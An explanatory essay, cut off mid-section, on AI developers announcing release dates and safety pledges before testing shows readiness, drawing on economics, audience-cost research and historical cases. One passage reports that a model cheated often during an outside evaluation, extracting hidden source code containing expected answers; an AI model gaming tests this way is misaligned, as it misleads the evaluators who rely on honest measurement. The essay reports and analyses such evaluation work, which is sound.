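# Public Promises by AI Developers Before Testing Shows They Can Be Kept

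## What does it mean to commit before readiness has been evaluated?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. They also talk in public about models they have not finished testing, and sometimes about models they have not begun to train. They name release dates, say what a future system will be able to do, pledge to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous, and sign contracts for computing power years ahead. Customers, investors and governments make plans around these statements. Often, only later tests by the developer's staff and outside specialists show whether the developer can do what it said.

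### Commitment and readiness

A *public commitment* is a statement that an organisation will do, release or achieve something, made to outsiders who may rely on it. An *evaluation* is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. *Operational capacity* means the staff, computing power, security, money and procedures the organisation needs to carry out the commitment. *Evaluated readiness* means that completed tests show the organisation can meet the commitment safely and keep meeting it.

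Suppose a caterer promises a couple in May that she will serve dinner to 300 guests at their wedding in August. She has never cooked for more than 80. A trial dinner in June would be an evaluation, and so would a check that her kitchen can keep nuts away from allergic guests. Her ovens, waiters and refrigerated van are her operational capacity. She reaches evaluated readiness when the trial, the check and her operational capacity together show that she can feed 300 people without hurting any of them. Her promise in May came before that point, so she committed before her readiness had been evaluated, even if the wedding goes well. The problem with an early commitment is that the speaker does not yet have grounds for it, which is a different fault from saying something false.

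Suppose a developer announces in January that a model able to operate a customer's computer will reach every subscriber in March. The developer has to evaluate whether the model finishes ordinary tasks, whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and whether its filters stop people from using it for fraud. Its operational capacity must include enough servers for all those subscribers and enough people to watch for misuse. If the developer has shown only that the model finishes ordinary tasks, it is still far from evaluated readiness.

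### Forecast, target and promise

The strength of a statement like "The model will be available in March" depends on whether the developer means it as a forecast, a target, or a promise. A forecast is what the developer expects, a target is what it is aiming for, and a promise commits it to making the model available then.

Forecasts, targets and promises create different obligations, which matter if a model expected in March has not been released by April. A developer that forecast the release from a fair reading of the evidence was mistaken but has not wronged anyone. A developer that set a target owed a real effort to meet it, so it has misled people only if it never assigned staff to the work. A developer that promised the model owed the model itself, and now owes at least an explanation and perhaps compensation. The three also require different evidence beforehand. A developer can fairly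 say "We think March is about 70 per cent likely" halfway through testing, but an outright promise needs something close to evaluated readiness, or else a stated condition, as in "March, if the outside tests find no serious fault". The condition makes it a *conditional commitment*, which takes effect only if the test comes out as stated.

Audiences often hear the forecast as a promise, and understandably so. The word "will" can express either, and a developer that predicts its own release, unlike a weather forecaster, is talking about something it decides. Qualifications also tend to drop out when others repeat the forecast. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI said access would widen to all approved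 customers of its security programme "over the coming weeks". A security firm waiting for access will probably schedule work around that, but OpenAI could reply that it had only described its plans. The strength of the commitment depends on whether OpenAI used "will", "expects to" or "aims to", which a reader cannot tell from the news report.

A company has arguably made a promise, whatever it privately meant, if it controls the outcome, knows that others will act on its words and leaves out any qualification. Careless listening therefore doesn't fully explain why people hear such statements as promises.

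### Four kinds of commitment

The most familiar kind of early commitment concerns products and their release dates. Announcing a product before it is ready to supply is called *preannouncement*, and the announcement may give a specific date or only a rough time such as "later this year".

A claim about what an existing model can do can be tested today, but a capability target, such as OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, describes a system that nobody can test yet.

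Safety pledges are promises to test, to protect or to hold back. Many appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which set conditions for halting deployment.

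Contracts for computing power belong on the list, although they rarely read like announcements. A developer agrees to pay for data-centre capacity for models it has not yet designed. These contracts are promises in the strict sense, because the supplier can sue to enforce them. They also tend to come earliest, since a data centre has to be built before a developer can train a model in it.

### From training to general release

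During training, staff can test checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the EU's AI Act, includes this kind of testing. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as after a given amount of training computation. These tests indicate how a model is developing, but they cannot establish how the finished product will behave, because later training and safeguards change it. Developers usually set capability targets and sign computing contracts before this stage.

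In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI would open the training phase to outside assessment. Outsiders have seldom seen a model this early. OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access.

Internal tests of the finished or nearly finished model come next. The developer's staff try to draw out everything the model can do, and then attack its safeguards. They learn a great deal, but a model can score so high that the tests no longer measure the limits of its abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The models had by then reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A release date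 announced at this stage depends on evidence of that sort, which the audience cannot check.

Outside tests provide a second opinion, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes testers' access to the model as being at the developer's discretion. It reports that testers have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Often they have "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model prompts and read its answers but cannot examine its inner workings.

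Even a completed outside test may leave the main question open. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if the cheating attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said it changed no conclusions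 after OpenAI's review, but it warned the public against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

Many product announcements come at the next stage, staged access, when a limited group can use the model and everyone else can read about it. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that the model first appeared as a preview for a "small group of trusted partners". Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and widened access on 13 October, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. For the later Gemini 4 Carbon, Google began with cyber-defence specialists and gave no date for general availability. It intends to widen access after hearing from the first users and adjusting the safeguards. This is close to a conditional commitment, though Google stated no test that the model must pass. Some restrictions are never lifted. TecAdmin's *November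 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to verified organisations, while the related Fable 5.2 went on general sale the same day.

A developer can learn from staged access how vetted users fare with a model, but learns how strangers will abuse it only after general release. Under the EU code, signatories therefore carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and monitor it afterward. The assessment works as a *readiness gate*, a rule that nobody takes the next step until specified evidence exists. However, the gate applies to the release, and the measure that creates it has no rule about when a company may announce one.

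### How long outside testers have had

The best-known figure for testing time comes from the same code. In its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to giving evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods. Another provision extends adequate time to independent outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) at one point describes the 20 days as a requirement, which is stronger than the code's wording. The chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

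Pre-deployment safety testing has mostly lasted less than four working weeks. The fullest list of testing times is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled it from developers' and testers' documents with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked it. The list includes only disclosed durations, so it may not represent the industry. The table gives a selection.

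| Model and release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of work |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
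| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 has the longest documented testing window among recent models. According to miclchen, METR received a first version on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. There are exactly 20 working days from 10 July to the eve of release, but only 16 to the eve of the preliminary results. So even this window reaches the code's figure only if the days after METR reported back count as testing time.

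The value of an evaluation depends on more than its length. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that increased access had made a more meaningful evaluation possible than with past models. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about GPT-5, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

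Still, a short testing period limits what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often identify only the obvious weaknesses, because they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer periods allow both, but they tie up the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the version tested differs from the one customers get. A developer that wants outside results before it names a date will therefore often ask for results on an unfinished model.

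The public waits longer for evaluation results than the developer does. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-5 report to the day of the model's release. METR's GPT-4o report is dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after that model's launch. Anyone who relied on an earlier announcement about either model did so without METR's report on it.

### Three ways of running ahead

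A commitment can be premature because the ability is unproven, its safety is untested, or the means to sustain it are missing. For example, a caterer who promises to feed 300 people may have any or all of these problems if they have never cooked for that many, have not checked the food for nuts, or have no van.

A model's ability to meet a target is unproven before the model exists, and sometimes remains unproven afterward. For example, METR's data would neither have soundly supported nor refuted a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could reliably handle 50-hour tasks.

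Safety testing is often only partly complete when a model is released. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it gave early versions to the testing organisation Apollo Research, but Apollo made no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by miclchen, developing the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time. Government testers in Britain and the United States did examine the model, and the British testers had three working days. Anthropic therefore had some safety evidence at release, but not what a formal assessment by Apollo might have added.

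A lack of means is the hardest of the three for an outsider to see. OpenAI's plan to admit outside assessors during training requires assessors with time to spare, secure ways to show them an unfinished model, and employees to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may lack people with experience of this. OpenAI may have had everything arranged by September 2026, but its announcement named no partners or terms, so its audience could not tell.

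More testing can fix the first two faults, even if it shows that the promise cannot be kept, but it cannot provide staff or servers. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber would go from a small group to every approved customer of the programme within weeks. Good test results alone could not have justified that schedule, because it also depended on whether OpenAI could support and monitor that many more users.

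## Why announce before testing is finished, and how does the announcement change the later decision?

A developer that announces a release date before finishing its tests takes a risk it could avoid by waiting a few more weeks, so it presumably expects to gain something by announcing early. Most of the gain comes from other people changing their plans in response, but those changes also make the announcement harder to retract if the tests go badly.

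### What speaking early can gain

A bank that hears in January about a model due in March can put off signing with a rival developer. It can also use the two months to have its lawyers and security staff review the purchase. The developer keeps a sale it might have lost and starts earning from it sooner.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed why early news can matter much more than this in some markets. It studied goods, such as telephones, that become more useful as more people own compatible ones. The people who already own the old product are its "installed base". If users have to change over gradually, the first to switch bear most of the trouble of incompatibility, so a better product can fail because nobody wants to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". A market can also switch too readily to the new product, because new buyers ignore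 the loss to the old users they leave stranded ("excess momentum").

In a hypothetical market, ten firms buy software, one each month, and a new product will be ready in month six. If nobody knows it is coming, the first five firms buy the old product. The sixth finds five users of the old product and none of the new, so it joins them. If the seller announces the new product in month one, the first five may wait, and all six can adopt it together in month six. The new product is the same in both cases, and it need not be better than the old one. Farrell and Saloner discuss preannouncement alongside temporary price cuts, which they found can keep a competitor out of a market permanently.

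Language models fit this theory only loosely, because a firm can often switch from one developer's model to another's with modest changes. The theory fits better when a firm has built its software and working habits around one developer's tools, and better still if outside programmers write add-ons for whichever system has the most users. Early announcements probably do keep some AI customers from going to a competitor, though the effect is weaker than in the ten-firm story.

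In Farrell and Saloner's model, buyers and sellers have the same information. Later economic models assumed that only the seller knows when the product will be ready. In those models, some firms announce false dates unless buyers are unlikely to believe them. A developer that has not finished testing does not know the true date either, so it can sincerely announce a March release and show no signs of dishonesty to customers who look for them.

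Customers waiting for an announced product also stop buying the one already on sale, which is popularly believed to have ruined the computer maker Osborne in the 1980s. AI developers face less of this risk because many of their customers pay a monthly subscription and get the new model without making another purchase.

Announcements also bring in money and people. The caterer who promised in May to feed 300 guests can use the couple's deposit to hire ovens and waiters, which she could not have afforded if she had waited to promise until she was ready. An AI developer that says it will build an automated researcher gives investors a reason to pay for the computers and ambitious scientists a reason to apply. The American pledge of 1961 to land a man on the moon is a famous example, since it helped bring in the money and people needed to keep it.

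The effect on rivals is less certain. A smaller company may drop a similar product when it learns that a large developer has one coming, and a large developer may announce to keep its users from leaving for a newcomer. But a rival may instead hurry its own release, and the announcement then shortens testing for everyone.

### Binding oneself

Besides informing outsiders, an announcement can help an organisation control itself. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining during the Cold War, explained how someone can gain by giving up freedom of choice. For example, a general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat. His soldiers know this, and an enemy who sees the bridge burning has good reason to expect a fight.

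Inside a company, a public release date similarly gives engineers who could always add one more feature a reason to stop, and managers who were competing for computing power a reason to agree. A partner that was unsure whether the project was serious sees that the developer has publicly committed to it.

A developer that announces a public date can still back out, but it would then face a *reneging cost*, which is what an organisation loses by going back on a commitment, beyond the ordinary losses from delay. These losses may include refunds, lost customers, a lower share price or embarrassment for the chief executive. The announcement binds the developer only because withdrawing it would cause such losses. Self-binding is therefore most attractive when the developer already knows that it will want to go ahead, which it does not know before testing is finished.

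### The price of backing down

Political scientists have given most attention to the part of the reneging cost imposed by people who saw the commitment made, which they call the *audience cost*. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between states as a "war of attrition", a contest in which both sides hold out until one gives way or attacks. At every moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost at home, which is higher the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

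In Fearon's model, backing down harms a leader more the longer he waits, so a leader who is bluffing does better to give in early. One who carries on therefore gives his opponent reason to believe that he would rather fight than yield. Each side in the model can learn in this way what the other really wants, and so whether an attack makes sense.

Greater audience costs do not always help the leader who can generate them. Later game-theoretic work found that they may weaken a state's diplomacy if, for example, the prize is small compared with the losses from attacking. The leader can then get stuck in a dispute over something of little value.

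Similarly, a developer probably loses more by breaking its promise the longer it waits. On the day of the announcement, nobody has acted on it. Two months later, the bank has turned down the rival's offer, a software firm has rebuilt its product around the promised model, and the developer's sales staff have quoted the date in a hundred meetings. The same bad test result is easier to act on in the first week than in the last, but the most informative tests tend to come late because they need a nearly finished model.

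### Do audiences really punish?

Audience costs are hard to observe in the historical record. Leaders who expect to be punished severely for backing down will avoid making the threat or will carry it out, so the record should contain few who threatened, retreated and suffered for it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments within public opinion surveys. Some respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which the president threatened to use force and then backed down, while others read that the president stayed out from the start. American troops stayed at home in both versions, so a difference in approval would reflect the broken threat. Respondents thought worse of the president who backed down across a wide range of conditions, and the penalty was larger when the president had escalated further.

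*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* objects that Tomz showed that presidents lose approval by backing down from a threat, but didn't compare that loss with the loss from going to war. A president might lose more approval by fighting than by retreating, in which case the threat isn't credible. The paper's two large randomised survey experiments measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of the crisis, including war.

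The objection also applies to AI developers. Customers may complain about a model that arrives six weeks late, but their complaints push the developer towards release only if they would be less angry about a model that arrived on time and emptied a user's bank account. A developer that expects its audience to notice both the delay and the harm will consider both when deciding whether to release.

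A more damaging criticism came in 2011 from political scientists who looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of them. Leaders rarely made threats that clearly committed them, because they thought it imprudent. The public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's deeds matched his words, and it cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The threatened authoritarian governments did not reason about audience costs in the way the theory assumes. The researchers did find that audience costs played a secondary part in a few cases, but in all of these the public had wanted a tough line before any threat was made.

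The survey experiments and the historical search are compatible. People may dislike a broken threat when they read about one in a survey, even though careful leaders seldom make a threat and then break it, and other concerns usually matter more. Both findings have parallels in the AI industry. OpenAI's phrase for wider access to GPT-6 Cyber, "Over the coming weeks", is wording a prudent leader would choose, because it is hard to say on which day it becomes false. Customers may care far more about whether a model works than about whether it came out in March. Investors who fear that a developer is falling behind may punish it for being late even if it never gave a date. In that case the pressure comes from competition, and keeping quiet would do little to relieve it.

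Research on military disputes found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do, because a small elite can punish the leader if its members can act together. A developer has no voters, but a handful of large investors and corporate customers might punish its chief executive in the same way. They have more at stake than an ordinary newspaper reader, and they can contact the chief executive directly.

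What the audience can find out matters as much as who it is. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) traced audience costs to citizens' ability to punish leaders for policies that citizens would reject if they knew what the leaders know. Citizens therefore need to learn whether a policy is good. They can listen to the government and the opposition, which both have political motives for what they say, or rely on the media, whose reports are noisy and may be biased.

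Outsiders can see when an AI developer misses an announced date, but they cannot see a bad test result until someone publishes it. If the developer delays because of that result, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was being cautious or incompetent. If it releases anyway, they may never learn that it had a reason to wait. They therefore tend to punish a delay more reliably than a rash release.

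### When the people who promised also judge the results

This reasoning assumes that the developer calmly weighs what it would lose by breaking its promise against the evidence. Psychologists have suggested that people also stick with failing projects because they chose them, a tendency known as *escalation of commitment*.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students role-play investment decisions at a company with falling income. The company's directors had decided to put an extra $10 million into product development at either its consumer division or its industrial division. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that somebody else had chosen it. The students then saw five more years of figures, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money while the other one recovered. Finally, they divided another $20 million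 between the divisions. Students gave the failing division far more when they had chosen it themselves than when somebody else had.

The finding became famous, but later results have been mixed. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated the exercise in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had used. Participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. Whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83), and they did not give detectably more to a failing division because they had chosen it (p = 0.70 for the interaction). Only about one in nine split the money evenly, so boredom is an unlikely explanation.

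Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues reasonably left this step out of their replication, because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it and writing might have helped those students remember the case. But a chief executive who announces a product has to justify it publicly, so Staw's original study resembles an announcement more closely than the replication does.

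Other replications have not settled the matter. Białek and colleagues recount that earlier researchers found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. The entry for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one mixed result and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw.

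The broader literature supports the general idea more strongly. A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that money and time already spent are associated with escalation. An experiment with 390 managers, whom the researchers held accountable for a failing course of action, also found broad support for an effect of past spending. It seems reasonable to expect that a developer's sunk costs will weigh on its decision. It is much less certain whether the person who made the announcement will be especially stubborn about it.

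People may even be rewarded for stubbornness. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 participants. Observers judged people who stuck to a course of action more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. Those who persisted did turn out to be more trustworthy, so the observers had reason to trust them. A chief executive who presses on after a discouraging test may know that investors admire persistence. This reward comes from other people, so it is a problem for safety even if Staw was wrong about the psychology.

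Personal involvement can also affect how people judge evidence. Researchers have found that managers rate employees more generously if they hired them. The executive who announced a model may likewise interpret a doubtful test result favorably, although nobody has shown this for AI releases. The usual remedy is to decide in advance what will count as failure. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of reducing people's commitment to losing projects. Two of the most effective were making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker and setting minimum targets beforehand. A readiness gate is such a target if the developer writes it down before seeing the results.

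### A release decision in numbers

The reneging cost can change a decision even if nobody is stubborn, vain or dishonest. The following example uses invented numbers, which could be in millions of dollars.

A developer has built a model whose release may cause harm of 400. The developer would bear 100 of that through lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders would bear the other 300. Delaying the release long enough to remove the danger costs the developer 5. If it has publicly announced a date, breaking it costs another 10. The developer cares only about its own costs, so it releases whenever its expected share of the harm is smaller than the cost of delay. Writing *p* for the probability of harm, it releases if

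100 × *p* < 5, or *p* < 5%, when it has announced nothing, and

100 × *p* < 15, or *p* < 15%, when it has announced a date.

The announcement has tripled the risk that the developer will accept, and it has done so without changing the model or the tests.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the tests will indicate a 1% probability of harm, a 25% chance that they will indicate 10%, and a 15% chance that they will indicate 30%.

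| Probability of harm | Chance of this result | Developer's cost if it releases | Cost of delay, no date announced | Cost of delay, date announced | Decision with no date | Decision with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1 | 5 | 15 | Release | Release |
| 10% | 25% | 10 | 5 | 15 | Delay | Release |
| 30% | 15% | 30 | 5 | 15 | Delay | Delay |

The announcement changes the decision only in the middle row. A developer that has made no announcement releases after the 1% result and otherwise delays, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. The expected harm to the developer and everyone else combined is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

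Once a developer has announced a date, its expected loss is 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 15 = 5.35. Total expected harm rises to 0.6 × 4 + 0.25 × 40 = 12.4, about five times its earlier level.

Announcing therefore costs the developer an extra 5.35 − 2.6 = 2.75, so the developer gains if the announcement brings in more than that from customers, investors and recruits. But the announcement adds 10 to total expected harm, and outsiders bear 7.5 of it. Counting their losses, the announcement is worth making only if it brings in more than 2.75 + 7.5 = 10.25. If it brings in between 2.75 and 10.25, a developer that calculates correctly will announce, even though the developer and outsiders together will be worse off.

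### Changing the assumptions

Most of the trouble comes from harm that falls on other people. If the developer had to pay for all 400 of the harm, a public date would raise its threshold only from 1.25% to 3.75%, and it would still delay after a 10% result. The announcement would then change no release decision and would only cost the developer 10 more in the 40% of cases where it delays. So a company that bears the full consequences of a release can announce early at its own risk, and outsiders have little reason to object.

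The size of the reneging cost also matters, but it changes the decision only at certain thresholds. If breaking the date costs less than 5, the developer delays after a 10% result, as it would have without the announcement. If breaking the date costs more than 25, the developer releases even after a 30% result, and the tests no longer influence the decision. The historians' doubts about audience costs matter here because, if customers quickly forgive a late model, the announcement may do no harm beyond hurting the developer's pride.

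The loss from breaking an announced date grows as the launch approaches, so when a test result arrives can matter as much as what it shows. Suppose that loss is 3 in the week after the announcement and 10 by launch week. If a 10% result arrives in the first week, the developer delays, because the total loss is 8 from delaying and 10 from releasing. By launch week, the total loss from delaying is 15, so the developer releases despite the same result.

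The tests may also fail to finish in time, which is a realistic worry when outside testers get a week or two. Before any results arrive, the probability of harm in the example averages 7.6%. A developer that has announced nothing will hold the model back, because 7.6% is above its 5% threshold. Announcing a release date raises that threshold to 15%, so the developer will release the model without test results, and total expected harm rises to 30.4.

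Defenders of early commitment can fairly reply that the example holds the risk fixed. The caterer's deposit paid for her ovens, and a developer's announcement might raise money for better safeguards. If that money cut every probability of harm to a fifth of its original level, the results would become 0.2%, 2% and 6%. The developer would then release regardless of the test results, and total expected harm would be 6.08. That is about half the 12.4 of the earlier announcement but still more than the 2.4 of keeping quiet, because the developer would release in cases where it would otherwise have waited. If the money cut the risk to a twentieth, expected harm would fall to 1.52, and the announcement would leave outsiders safer than keeping quiet.

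So the reply can be right, but only if the improvement is large and the developer spends the money on safeguards. The example also leaves out the benefits to people of having the model sooner. A hospital, for instance, could use it to catch errors in prescriptions. If those benefits are large, some of the extra releases are worth their risk.

The reneging cost can also favour caution. Suppose the developer has pledged not to release a model if tests put the probability of harm above 5%, and breaking the pledge would cost it 10. Tests then put the probability at 10%, which makes the expected cost of harm from release 10. If no release date has been announced and delay costs 5, the developer would wait even without the pledge. But if a rival's launch raises the cost of delay to 12, the developer would release if it had made no pledge, because 10 is less than 12. The pledge raises the total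 cost of release to 20, so the developer waits.

A developer may well have made both promises. After a 10% result, delaying breaks the date and costs 15, while releasing breaks the pledge and costs 20, so the developer delays. Total expected harm returns to 2.4. The pledge raises the developer's expected cost by 1.25, from 5.35 to 6.6, but saves outsiders 7.5.

But everyone will notice if the model does not appear on the promised day, while outsiders will learn of a broken pledge only if they learn the test result. If they have a 40 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss from breaking the pledge falls from 10 to 4. The total expected loss is then 14 for releasing and 15 for delaying, so the developer releases. With these numbers, the developer keeps the pledge only if outsiders have a more than 50 per cent chance of discovering a breach.

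## What happened when states made commitments without the means to keep them?

In 1943 the American newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann proposed that a country should run its foreign policy like a solvent business, keeping its commitments and its power in balance, "with a comfortable surplus of power in reserve". Classics of Strategy's *Walter Lippmann, U.S. Foreign Policy* gives his narrow definitions of both terms. A commitment is an obligation abroad that the country may eventually have to meet by going to war. Power is the force needed to prevent that war or, failing that, to win it.

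*Coping with the Lippmann Gap* (Huntington, 1987) summarised Lippmann's view that when a country's commitments outgrow its power, it becomes "insolvent" and its citizens quarrel over foreign policy. Lippmann thought the United States had been insolvent from 1789 to 1823 and became solvent when it limited its commitments to the western hemisphere.

The surplus matters because estimates can be wrong and two obligations can fall due at the same time. A caterer with exactly enough ovens for 300 guests can't feed them all if one oven breaks. The rule doesn't specify whether a country must have the power when it makes its promise or only when somebody calls on it to act.

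### Britain's guarantee to Poland

German troops occupied the Czech lands on 15 March 1939, less than six months after Hitler had promised at Munich to respect what was left of Czechoslovakia. On 31 March the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that the British government would at once give Poland "all support in their power" if any action clearly threatened Polish independence and the Polish government considered it vital to resist. *The British guarantee to Poland* (2009) quotes the pledge. Chamberlain had called the international outlook "serene" only two weeks earlier, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the context* (2019).

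Britain had almost no means of helping Poland directly. RealClearHistory's *Britain's Fatal Polish Guarantee* (2012) quotes the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, as advising that "we could give no direct help by land, sea or air". But they also told Chamberlain that if Britain had to fight Germany, it had better do so with Poland and France as allies. The two pieces of advice are consistent because Poland could still help Britain by forcing Germany to fight on two fronts.

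Ministers therefore knew about the gap, and the German government could tell from a map that it existed. The Poles had reason to hope for more help, because in May French commanders agreed to launch a major offensive about two weeks after France mobilised.

Germany invaded on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. British aircraft attacked German warships and dropped leaflets on German cities, while the French army advanced a few miles into the Saar and then withdrew. The Soviet Union invaded from the east on 17 September, and organised Polish resistance ended in early October. William Strang, a Foreign Office official, later said of the guarantee, "It was in virtue of this that we went to war" (*A Fatal Guarantee*, History Today).

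Britain had promised Poland all the support in its power, and in September 1939 that was very little. Britain literally kept its promise, but the Poles had needed to know how much support to expect, and they couldn't tell that from the wording. Chamberlain had also let the Polish government judge when its independence was at stake, so Britain had given up part of the decision about when to fight.

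Historians disagree about whether the guarantee to Poland was a mistake. *Poland, the Danzig Question and the Outbreak of the Second World War* describes it as a political gesture to warn Germany off and a last attempt to avert war. British and French planners accepted in the spring of 1939 that Poland's fate would depend on who won the whole war, so on this reading nobody in London expected to rescue Poland. The guarantee failed because it didn't deter Hitler, and Poland suffered as a result.

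Critics reply that the guarantee failed to deter Hitler because Britain seemed undecided. Offstein (1966), in *The British Guarantee to Poland, March 31, 1939*, argued that the government was trying to combine firmness with appeasement. This led the British public and the German leaders to expect opposite things, and it alienated the Russians, who had the one army that could have reached Poland. Poland had rejected the German demands on 26 March, five days before Chamberlain announced the guarantee, which counts against the harsher charge that it encouraged the Poles to refuse a settlement with Germany over the port of Danzig.

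### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) able to reach any part of the globe. Such missiles could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. In November 1958 Moscow claimed to have begun producing them in series, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. That month Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave Berlin.

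Unlike Chamberlain, Khrushchev said he already had the weapons he described. His statements were therefore false reports more than early promises, but they committed him in a similar way. He had threatened Western governments with a missile force, and he needed them to keep believing it existed until his engineers could build it.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about how large the force was. Air Force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet ICBMs, while analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought there were no more than a dozen. There were four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. According to an essay published by the CIA (1975), the dispute arose from a huge "information gap", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. In September 1961, the official estimate of operational Soviet missiles fell from 140–200 to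 10–25 (Weapons and Warfare).

By then the supposed "missile gap" had helped John F. Kennedy in the presidential election of 1960. Kennedy probably did not yet know for certain that the real gap favoured the United States, since official estimates still credited the Soviet Union with dozens of missiles in the summer of 1961. Air & Space Forces Magazine asserts that he knew all along, because the CIA and the military had briefed him during the campaign. Day also rejects the story that Kennedy was kept uninformed until he took office.

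The United States meanwhile built a large missile force. According to Weapons and Warfare, by the end of October 1962 it had 96 Atlas, 54 Titan and 10 Minuteman ICBMs, eight times as many as the Soviet Union, which had 20 unreliable ones. The American total excludes missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union eventually built the force that Khrushchev had boasted of. An American estimate published by the US State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, but the American force had grown as well.

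How much of the American build-up Khrushchev caused is disputed. His boasts gave supporters of a larger force a good argument in the late 1950s, but the Soviet Union had also put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, which frightened Americans more than any speech. The Air Force had its own reasons for wanting more missiles. Kennedy also expanded the programme in the spring of 1961, after his defence secretary had told reporters that there was no missile gap, and he continued the expansion after the September estimate.

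For about four years the bluff won Khrushchev attention and made his opponents somewhat more cautious. In October 1961 the American government announced that its nuclear forces were superior, and Khrushchev still had only a few long-range missiles. Many historians think he sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that shortage.

### The safe areas in Bosnia

The best-documented case is the United Nations (UN) promise to towns in Bosnia. War began there in April 1992 between the mainly Muslim (Bosniac) government side and Bosnian Serb forces armed from the old Yugoslav army. The UN Security Council had banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia in 1991, which preserved the Serbs' advantage in weapons. By the spring of 1993, Bosnian Serb forces were about to take Srebrenica, a small eastern town full of refugees.

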